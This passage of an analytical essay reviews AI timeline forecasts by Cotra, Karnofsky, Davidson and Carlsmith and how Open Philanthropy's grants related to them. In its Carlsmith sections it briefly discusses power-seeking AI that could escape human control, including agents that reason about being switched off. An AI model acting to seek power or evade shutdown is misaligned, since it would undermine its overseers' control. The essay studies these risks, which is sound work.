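In August 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her new probabilities were roughly 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier probability for 2036 was 15%, so the odds about tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. This means she was treating what she had learned since 2020 as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

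Her most important reason for the ten-year shift was that she had chosen an easier milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could quickly produce better ones that automated everything else. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI researchers who made the field ten times faster would get there in one year.

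The lower bar also changed her view of horizons. She had expected that a transformative model would need to master new skills efficiently, and that training this ability would take long horizons. A model that only had to speed up AI research might not need this ability, because programming gives quick feedback and there is a lot of code to learn from. She began to give explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

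Another reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the worked example above, correcting this alone moves the medium-horizon date from 2046 to about 2042. She had also assumed that progress in hardware and algorithms would follow fixed trends, but profitable AI products would probably attract more investment and speed up both. Deep learning had continued to improve for two more years without stalling, and on some benchmarks it had improved faster than forecasters expected.

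Cotra also had reasons to lengthen the forecast. The 2022 Chinchilla result showed that large models need more training data than Cotra had assumed, so training a network of a given size takes more compute. Commenters objected that it was strange to lengthen a forecast because researchers had found a more efficient way to train. Cotra was also somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models, but this became a much weaker reason for a longer forecast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

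Cotra acknowledged other things that might have influenced her. A large revision would make her earlier report look worse, which gave her a reason to change her estimate too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation, and much less to events. That makes it harder for an outsider to judge than the original model, where every number was in a spreadsheet.

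Cotra has since shortened her timeline again, to roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% for the same dates. Her newer figures are for a considerably weaker milestone than the draft's transformative AI, so this comparison overstates how far she has moved.

### How the inputs have fared

By early 2026, enough data existed to compare the draft's trends with what had happened. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model, which Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Crox took his figures from Epoch AI.

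Alexander concluded that Cotra had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. However, he compared growth rates, which don't show whether any single training run cost $1 billion in 2025, as she had forecast. She had also left out the length of training runs, which companies had begun to increase.

Cotra's large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. Alexander's explanation is that her main source measured progress on an easy image-classification task, for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

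The mistake is big enough to account for most of the difference between Cotra's median and the much earlier dates that many forecasters now give. If algorithms improve threefold each year with no ceiling on their progress, the medium-horizon date in the worked example moves from 2046 to 2032. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown without slowing it down, the date would have been 2038. Her cautious adjustment therefore accounts for eight of the fourteen years. The other six come from the Hernandez and Brown study, which was a poor guide to the most advanced models.

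Multiplying the trends gives the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation available adjusted for how well developers can use it. Alexander reports that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while he says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4, but she expected spending to rise faster before then. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

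Some critics came close to predicting that this input would matter most, though that would have been hard to foresee in 2020. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and mentioned the algorithm forecast almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have given more probability to very early dates, which matter most to a funder deciding how to respond to short timelines. Epoch AI, however, urged caution in its 2022 summary because an earlier, widely cited estimate of the growth in training compute had erred in the other direction and turned out to be too high.

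The anchors are harder to assess. Alexander's view that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out seems premature. He argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. But H describes how long a model waits for feedback in training, and a model trained on short horizons may go on to perform long tasks, as in the essay example. The anchor also requires 10^32 FLOP, which effective compute would not reach until about 2028 if it started from GPT-3 in 2020 and grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

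Alexander thinks the draft was mostly successful forecasting, ruined by one bad number. In his view, computation did turn out to drive progress, and progress was smooth enough to measure. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), a reply posted three days later, rejects this. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process behind them is sound, and that an anchor made up mostly of the computation done by nematodes was a sign that it wasn't. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that the estimate barely changes without them. That is true of the median, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust the middle anchor.

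Alexander and the reply also differ on whether the new method Yudkowsky warned about has arrived. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses computation when the model runs rather than during training. The reply describes this as just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant and credits it with much of the recent acceleration. Alexander considers it too small to count, because the anchors are many orders of magnitude apart. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late and that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress was implausibly low. But he also expected the existing approach to stall, and most of the progress since 2020 has come from scaling it up.

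## The 2021 estimates, and whether the numbers had changed since 2016

In 2021 Karnofsky gave the dates he had left open in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He used these figures in a post on 17 August and set out the evidence for them on 7 September in *AI timelines* (2021).

Both posts belong to *Most Important Century*, which ran on Karnofsky's personal blog, Cold Takes. Open Philanthropy later described the blog as outside his work there. But Karnofsky was the organisation's co-chief executive, and he explained that it had produced many of the reports he relied on, partly to inform its own grants. The three probabilities were his own estimates, based on research that was largely Open Philanthropy's.

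### What Karnofsky was forecasting

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* focuses on what Karnofsky called PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially everything humans do to speed up science and technology. He thought the shortage of human minds held research back. PASTA systems could copy themselves and look for cheaper ways to run more copies, so research could accelerate very quickly. His probabilities were for something enough like PASTA to count as transformative.

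If "more than 10%" is read as exactly 10%, the three figures imply that the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, averages 0.7% up to 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% for the rest of the century. The fall after 2060 makes sense if computing power is the main obstacle. Cotra's model gave about an even chance that developers could afford a sufficient training run by the early 2050s. The longer transformative AI took to arrive after that, the more likely it would be that the obstacle was something other than computing power.

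Karnofsky used the timeline in a larger argument that this could be the most important century. If transformative AI arrived this century, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these by the two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century gives about 33% for the first outcome and 17% for both. He put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30%. The timeline does not depend on either of the later steps.

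### The survey and the biological anchors

Karnofsky wanted to base his forecast on a measurable quantity that changes steadily, rather than on how impressive AI systems looked. For example, water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but someone who knows that it is warming and that it boils at 212° can predict them. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he recalled one researcher friend thinking a new result was huge and another thinking the same result was minor. Computers had also beaten the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, so nobody could count on AI progressing in order from school exams to doctorates.

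He relied on two direct estimates and used a third, lower one to test whether they were too extreme to believe.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors draft | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's forecast from past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

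The survey row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and uses only its earlier set of dates, for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for that was about 2061, compared with about 2138 for the full automation of labour. Researchers who were asked about automating AI research gave about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks machines would supposedly do better than humans by 2061. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions, and called the survey consistent with his view but possibly not very informative.

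That seems right, since the same survey would have supported a median in the next century if he had chosen the labour wording. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports another reason for caution. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected such machines in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in about 74. Yet more than half of respondents guessed that they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher.

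Karnofsky found Cotra's biological anchors draft the most informative forecast available. He thought her model was more likely to give dates that were too late than too early, mainly because it left out cheaper routes to transformative AI and probably assumed longer training tasks than necessary. But he had an "intuitive preference" for erring on the cautious side, and his final figures stayed close to hers.

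Karnofsky published no formula for combining the inputs. The simple average of the three figures for 2100 is 57%, ten points below his own estimate. Giving Davidson's figure a weight of 15% and splitting the rest evenly between the survey and the anchors produces almost exactly his two-thirds. He probably did no such calculation, but it shows roughly how little Davidson's figure lowered his estimate.

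### Davidson's forecast from past effort

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson worked out what someone who knew almost nothing about how AI works should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive. This hypothetical person went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only a yearly note on how much effort has gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay a human. He chose 2036 as his main date so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 claim.

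He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant chance. If something has failed to happen in N trials, the rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will fail to happen in the next one. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another year without it is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after, and so on. Over sixteen years these fractions multiply to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

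Davidson thought this was much too high. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so a person using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, chosen by considering how often serious scientific fields achieve their most ambitious goals and how often a technology transforms work and society. After 64 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 364. The chance of sixteen more failures is then 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

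The first-year chance matters more than any other input, and Davidson admitted that it was highly subjective. He favoured values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which give a 1% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. The record of failure matters surprisingly little, since sixty-four years of failure only reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must therefore have expected, before anyone had tried to build it, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

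Besides calendar years, Davidson counted attempts by percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers and in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, which meant many more "trials" would fit into the period to 2036. He assumed the number of researchers would grow by 11% a year, enough to multiply it by five in sixteen years. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted research and to 15% when he counted computation. He gave each of the three methods a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, for an overall estimate of about 8%. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18%.

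The forecast is less independent of Cotra's than it looks. Davidson took his assumptions about computing from her draft, and methods that use her lifetime and evolution anchors have 25 points of the total weight. If the whole weight on computation went to the other two methods, the forecast would be about 5%.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky used Davidson's forecast to answer people who found his dates too wild to believe. In an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he wrote that the anchors, the surveys and the forecasting site Metaculus all pointed to transformative AI this century. He used the other analyses mainly to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof".

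He wrote that Davidson's probabilities were lower than his own "but not much lower". This is true for 2036 but much less true for later dates. Moving from Davidson's 8% to 10% by 2036 requires evidence about AI itself that is only about 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 requires a factor of nearly seven, and moving from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 requires a factor of eight. Neither of these larger factors is enormous, but a person who distrusts both the survey and the anchors could reasonably accept 10% by 2036 and reject 50% by 2060. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because Davidson was forecasting AGI and PASTA could be narrower.

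Another objection is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, so if the future is as long as the past, the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky said this came close to his own biggest source of hesitation. He replied that people living near the start of a possibly very long civilisation are in an unusual position, and that it is reasonable to see a 10% chance of humanity launching a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He conceded that this was still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To justify the higher figure, he pointed to other signs that the period is unusual, such as a world economy that had grown more in two centuries than in all the rest of history.

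This objection is much stronger against the claim that this century is the most important one than against the timeline. The world could go through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution in 2055 and a larger one in 2300. A funder who needs to know when transformative AI may arrive doesn't have to decide which century will matter most.

Economic growth raises a more direct objection. The world economy had grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thought PASTA could raise that to 100% or more. He found the objection reasonable, and said it made him especially sceptical that PASTA would arrive by 2036. His reply was that growth had mostly accelerated over the long run of history. His colleague David Roodman had extended that acceleration forward in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and reached "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065.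 Roodman warned against reading much into the dates, because his model could not fully account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. The result shows that a few centuries of steady growth are a poor reason to rule out faster growth, but it is weak evidence for any particular decade.

Karnofsky also expected readers to ask why no community of experts agreed with him. He replied that no such community existed, because the question spans AI, neuroscience, economics and philosophy, and that waiting for one to form could use up the time available to prepare. He thought publishing the argument was the best way to attract a devastating rebuttal, if one existed, and he was willing to accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" to avoid missing something so important. These are good reasons to publish and to prepare, but they aren't evidence for his estimate of a 50% chance by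 2060.

Outside academics had reviewed most of the reports, though not Roodman's report or Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* judged his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cited. That judgment tests his reading of the evidence more than it tests whether the reports were right.

In his final figures, Karnofsky had put a one-third probability on a date after 2100, even though in the 2022 email he called specific arguments for such a date "reasonably close to nonexistent". He was probably allowing for the methods being wrong in ways nobody had identified.

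### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Joe Carlsmith, who had earlier estimated the brain's computation for Open Philanthropy, finished a report in April 2021 that is now published as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and financially feasible to build the kind of AI system he worried might seek power and escape human control.

Such a system has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also understands the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, for example, makes plans but lacks this understanding because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith deliberately set the standard low, and warned that some systems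 that met it might not be very threatening.

Karnofsky spent little time on the forecast and based it partly on his colleagues' work. He noted that Cotra's model gave a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Metaculus forecasters expected AI much sooner, and their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. If Karnofsky's yearly chance after 2060 is about 1%, his estimate for transformative AI by 2070 would have been about 55%. Carlsmith's higher figure doesn't show that he was more optimistic about AI progress, because the system he considered is easier to build than PASTA and only has to be feasible.

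The date also had a limited effect on his conclusion. When he posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. If he had been certain that such systems would be feasible, and had changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to about 8%. He described the views in the draft as his own rather than Open Philanthropy's, and as rough and unstable.

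### The estimates side by side

| Date | Author | Event | Chance by 2036 | Median year | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI, by the 2016 definitions | at least 10% | not given | Post on the organisation's blog, with the probability in the first person |
| September 2020 | Cotra | A transformative model becomes affordable to train | 18% | 2052, rounded to 2050 | Draft, not an institutional view |
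| March 2021 | Davidson | AGI | 8% | after 2100 | Report on the organisation's website; a starting point to adjust with other evidence |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI becomes feasible to build | not given; 65% by 2070 | not given, but before 2070 | Draft of personal views |
| August 2021 | Karnofsky | AI enough like PASTA to be transformative | more than 10% | about 2060 | Personal blog |

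Open Philanthropy as a whole did not adopt any of the five as its forecast. The 2016 post comes closest, because Karnofsky wrote it to explain a priority that the organisation was about to announce.

### Whether the view had moved

Karnofsky's two estimates look almost identical, and both cover the period up to 2036. In May 2016 he gave a probability of at least 10% within twenty years, and in 2021 he gave more than 10% within fifteen.

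But a forecaster who learns nothing new should usually lower the figure as the date approaches, because less time remains. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over twenty years implies a 0.9^(1/20) chance of going a year without transformative AI, and a 0.9^(15/20), or about 92.4%, chance of going the last fifteen years without it. By 2021 the original 10% should therefore have fallen to about 7.6%. Repeating 10% means that Karnofsky had come to think transformative AI by 2036 was slightly more likely than his earlier estimate implied. The change is small, raising the odds by only about a third.

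The drop could be even smaller. Karnofsky expected the field to keep growing, so he may have put most of his 10% in the later years. If he put only one percentage point in the first five years, nine points would remain out of 99, and the figure for 2021 would be 9.1%.

The larger difficulty is that both figures are lower bounds. Karnofsky's estimate could have risen from 12% in 2016 to 25% in 2021, or fallen from 25% to 12%, and he could have published the same two statements. When he summarized the anchors draft in his table of evidence, he reported Cotra's best guess for 2036, which was 18%, as ">10%". If he rounded his own view in the same way, it might have been close to hers. A constant yearly chance that gives a 50% cumulative chance by 2060 also gives about 23% by 2036.

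The forecast events also differ, because PASTA resembles only the research condition of 2016, and AI could also meet the earlier definition by doing most jobs or by transforming surveillance or weapons. Since PASTA is narrower in this respect, giving it the same probability would mean a greater shift towards early arrival. PASTA is broader in another respect. It only has to be capable of speeding up research, while the research condition required people to credit a resulting technology with a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's phrase "PASTA-like enough" makes the comparison even less precise.

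The other staff estimates do not fill the gap between 2016 and 2021 either. The four figures for 2036, in order of date, are 10%, 18%, 8% and 10%, but these differences do not show the organisation changing its mind twice within a year, because the methods differed. Cotra estimated when a training run would be affordable, Davidson deliberately left out most of what was known about AI, and Karnofsky read both before giving his own figure.

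Karnofsky was clearly willing to say more in 2021 than in 2016. The 2016 floor was compatible with a median in the next century, while in 2021 he gave a median of about 2060. He may have held that view all along, since his 2016 remark that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" fits reasonably well with a one-third chance that it comes after 2100. After several years of reports and outside reviews, he also believed the hypothesis about the most important century "more strongly than before". That is the best evidence that his thinking changed, though it concerns the broader hypothesis and gives no date.

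### Which definitions AI had met by late 2026

By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of research and software work with little help, but the world economy was still growing at an ordinary rate. Whether transformative AI had arrived therefore depends partly on the definition.

AI has not met the 2016 definitions. It falls well short of the jobs condition when measured by number of jobs, because much of the world's work is farming, building, cleaning and caring for people, which AI systems cannot do at close to a worker's cost. It comes closer when measured by wages, because office work in rich countries earns a large share of them, but people still direct and check too much of AI's office work for it to count as unaided. On the research condition, scientists still do most laboratory work, and nobody can yet credit a new industrial revolution to a technology that AI developed alone. No form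 of surveillance or autonomous weapon has brought about a transition on that scale either.

Karnofsky's short definition is harder to apply, because it depends on whether AI "precipitates" a transition. Historians might someday decide that the systems of 2026 had begun one. Britain already had steam engines in 1785, when growth figures showed very little sign of what was coming. At the moment, though, nobody can point to a change of that size.

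Cotra's definition calls for growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year, and no large economy is growing nearly that fast. That doesn't rule out transformative AI already existing, because she defined it by what it would do if people used it wherever it was profitable. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on Alexander's blog, suggests about ten years as a rough guess for the gap between capable AI and its spread through the economy. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. Growth could therefore stay ordinary for years after the necessary software exists. But the systems of 2026 would probably not meet the definition even with perfect adoption, because shortages of things that people still have to build and move would soon limit the growth from faster office work.

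Sales are a better measure of how quickly people are adopting AI. *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, includes a note that the annualised revenue of the AI company Anthropic had reportedly grown from $9 billion to $45 billion in about five months. This is extraordinary growth for a company, but $45 billion is less than a twentieth of 1% of the world economy. The letter describes the work as trying to understand how transformative AI "might become", so at least some of the staff thought the transformation was still to come.

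The AI systems of 2026 also fall short of PASTA, which would have to carry out every human activity that research requires, and of Davidson's AGI, which would have to match any human at virtually any cognitive task.

Carlsmith's definition is the one that AI has most plausibly met. AI agents make plans and carry them out, and they can reason about what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to switch them off. Hacking is on his list of powerful tasks, and according to the note on the letter, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He also required almost full automation, and the main doubt is whether AI can do that for any task on the list. If it can, an event he gave a 65% chance of happening by 2070 has happened more than forty years before that date, though it is also the weakest event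 in the table.

The absence of transformative AI by late 2026 is very weak evidence for or against Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. If the probability is spread evenly over twenty years, a 10% chance of transformative AI implies about a 95% chance of not having it by now, and a 1% chance implies about 99.5%. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely in 2016 should now give the lower one a probability of about 51%.

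Progress in AI is more informative, and it has mostly led forecasters to move their dates earlier. In early 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a median in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier again in its 2026 update, though one of its main milestones is the automation of coding rather than a transformed economy.

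If these forecasters are right, Karnofsky's median of 2060 was too late, but his statements about 2036 were true, because he gave 10% only as a lower bound. The forecasters could all be making the same mistake, since they watch the same systems and read one another's work. Even an arrival in 2035 would not strictly refute the 2060 median, which left some chance of an early date. It would show that a forecast of 40% by 2036 was better than one of 10%, but it is unclear from Karnofsky's published figures which was closer to his own view.

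## Grant writeups that gave no timeline

In fifteen other grant writeups from 2016 to 2021, Open Philanthropy gave no date or probability for transformative AI. These grants total about $107 million, more than three times the $30.5 million for the two grants whose writeups used the twenty-year horizon. About half of the $107 million went to a think tank at Georgetown University in a single grant.

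These fifteen pages cover some of the best-known recipients but only a small share of the more than 240 grants that Open Philanthropy eventually counted in the focus area. The last column of the table shows where a reader could find the case for working on AI risk at all.

| Grant | Amount | Stated length | Where to find the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Open Philanthropy's blog |
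| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | May 2016 post |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Earlier MIRI writeups and the focus area |
| AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2021 (four pages) | $6,870,000 | 5 years per class | Focus area |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 | $1,995,425 | none | Focus area |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2018 | $12,250,810 committed, out of up to £13,428,434 | 3 years | Focus area |
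| AI Impacts, 2016 | $32,000 | none | Focus area |
| AI Impacts, 2018 | $100,000 | 2 years | Focus area |
| AI scholarships, 2018 | $159,000 | 2 years | Focus area |
| Ought, 2019 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Focus area |
| Redwood Research, 2021 | $9,420,000 | none | Focus area |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Focus area |

Some of these amounts include later revisions, and part of the Future of Humanity Institute's money was for work on pandemics and other subjects.

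### One or two links from the 10% estimate

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises American policymakers on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* refers readers to the blog for the case for funding AI work. It also repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from Karnofsky's May 2016 post that puts AI research on "a very short list" of fast-moving sciences that might change the world. Karnofsky gives his 10% estimate two sentences later. Whoever wrote the CSET page had almost certainly seen the estimate and left it out. The writer also changed Karnofsky's "it seems to me" to "we see", presenting his opinion as the organisation's.

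Grant pages that only name the focus area are one link further from the estimate. On its page about the focus area, Open Philanthropy wrote that substantial progress in AI was possible in "the coming decades", called confident forecasts "difficult or impossible", and linked to the same May 2016 post. A direct link to the post is therefore poor evidence that timing mattered more to the CSET grant than to, say, the Redwood grant.

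On the 2019 MIRI page, Open Philanthropy referred to its past writeups, and the one from 2016 contains the advisors' objection about short timelines. The objection may therefore still have counted, but the committee that set the amount combined its members' judgements, so it is hard to say how much weight any one argument had.

The fellowship pages come closest to a statement about the future of AI. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* announced support for seven doctoral students in machine learning and said that progress in AI "may eventually lead to" changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolutions. This is the 2016 definition of transformative AI without the twenty years, and it is compatible with a median estimate of either 2040 or 2140. The staff used the same sentence in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, in the announcement of the 2020 class, and in *Open Phil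 AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, seven months after Cotra had circulated her draft.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, the month of its first MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The staff explained this grant in detail but gave no timeline, which is more significant than the same omission would be in a two-sentence summary.

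Open Philanthropy's staff made the grant mostly to help build a field. They expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. Researchers already in the field might be able to spend more time on it and do better work. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. The staff were studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of.

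All of these are good reasons whether transformative AI is fifteen years away or sixty. The staff set the size of their grant without waiting to hear whether the National Science Foundation would approve Russell's application for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. They explained that the decision was many months away and the competition was stiff, and did not cite short AI timelines.

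Open Philanthropy was experimenting with writing down the predictions behind its decisions to check later. For CHAI, the staff recorded one forecast, a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Because the forecast required both, the staff must have thought each at least 50% likely. The grant averages about $1.1 million a year, so unless CHAI spent it early, the centre would need roughly $900,000 a year from elsewhere to meet the spending condition. The forecast therefore mainly tested whether Russell could attract other money and the respect of people in the field.

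The staff recorded this forecast and none about transformative AI, which is unsurprising because they could check this one in 2018 but might have to wait until 2036 to check Karnofsky's. A timeline is also the same for every grant in the focus area. It can help a funder decide how much to spend on AI, but it helps them choose between two AI grants only if the early arrival of transformative AI would affect those grants differently. According to the advisors, MIRI's theoretical research would have fared badly in that case, and the staff mentioned the twenty-year horizon in the MIRI writeup. A centre that trains machine learning researchers would suffer less from early arrival.

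Open Philanthropy made a similar pair of grants in March 2017. In the OpenAI writeup, the staff explained the size of the grant by the chance that transformative AI would arrive early. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) is also detailed but gives no timeline. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, valued the original thinking of the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, and considered his *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. The staff worried that junior researchers had little supervision and that the institute had limited expertise in machine learning. They listed six questions to follow up on, covering topics such as new hires and research output, but none about how soon transformative AI might come.

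Karnofsky's timeline probably affected the CHAI grant through the earlier decision to make AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky had said that his view of timelines was important to that decision, and the staff wrote that they began to discuss a centre in concrete terms after making it.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years. The grant's page is a few lines long, and the only reason on it is that more money and a multi-year commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The new grant is slightly more than twice the size of the old one, but that is no sign of shorter timelines, since CHAI may have done well or Open Philanthropy may have had more to give. The figure also includes a revision from April 2024. Open Philanthropy had separately added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers,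 again without giving an AI timeline.

### Guessing a horizon from a grant's length

The OpenAI writeup gives a timeline with the phrase "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner." When a writeup gives no timeline, the length of the grant can look like evidence of one, because a funder who expected transformative AI very soon might seem unlikely to plan in five-year blocks.

The staff usually had more practical reasons for choosing how long a grant would last. They thought long-term support would help Russell recruit for CHAI. They wrote that a new centre like CSET needs a long commitment to get started, and that this was partly why the grant was so large. The fellowships probably lasted five years because an American doctorate takes about that long. When Open Philanthropy gave $525,000 in 2018 to Ought, a new organisation that hoped to use machine learning to help people think, it expected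 the money to last one to three years "depending how quickly they hire".

Funders with very different timelines could also have good reason to sign the same five-year grant agreement. Suppose one funder gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and another gives it 50%, and both assume a constant yearly chance. The chance that it arrives during the grant is 1 − 0.9^(5/20), or about 2.6%, for the first funder and 1 − 0.5^(5/20), or about 16%, for the second. Even the second funder thinks it about 84% likely that the grant will run its full course first. That funder may want trained researchers in place before the 2030s, while the first may see the money as the first instalment for a permanent institution.

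None of the grants in the table runs longer than five years, and Open Philanthropy could add money whenever it liked. CSET's original grant was meant to last until 2024, but Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million over three years. A thirty-year endowment would be better evidence of a funder's timeline, because it would be an odd choice for somebody who gave transformative AI a 50% chance within twenty years.

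Other features of a grant can mislead in the same way. The Future of Humanity Institute planned to put £1 million of its 2017 grant into reserves because it lived mostly on academic grants that came irregularly, and the staff thought reserves would let it make firm job offers. The reserves need not mean that Open Philanthropy was a patient funder. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the economist Robin Hanson $277,435 over three years to analyse scenarios in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of separate pieces of software. It could fund a study of this seemingly slow route to advanced AI without expecting AI to develop that way.

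The CSET page refers to the future but does not forecast when transformative AI will arrive. The staff expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept progressing quickly "in the coming years". Such demands could come long before transformative AI, because they require only a technology that worries people. The staff also thought the grant might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. They did not list the opposite risk, that CSET might come too late. This is consistent with a view that early arrival of transformative AI was possible but unlikely, though one line in a list of reservations is weak evidence.

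### The December 2020 post on AI governance

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, had also written the review of AI timelines that Karnofsky used in 2016. In December 2020, three months after Cotra's draft, he published a long explanation of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, institutions and norms that shape how AI affects society.

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser wrote of AI capabilities that would come into use "in the coming decades" and gave no probability. He cited the May 2016 post for the reasons behind the focus on transformative AI. He credited Cotra only with the phrasing of his definition of transformative AI, though he must have known that she had a forecast.

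Muehlhauser seems to have been more troubled by uncertainty about what would help than about when transformative AI would arrive. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make international politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or leave too little time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the funder does not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

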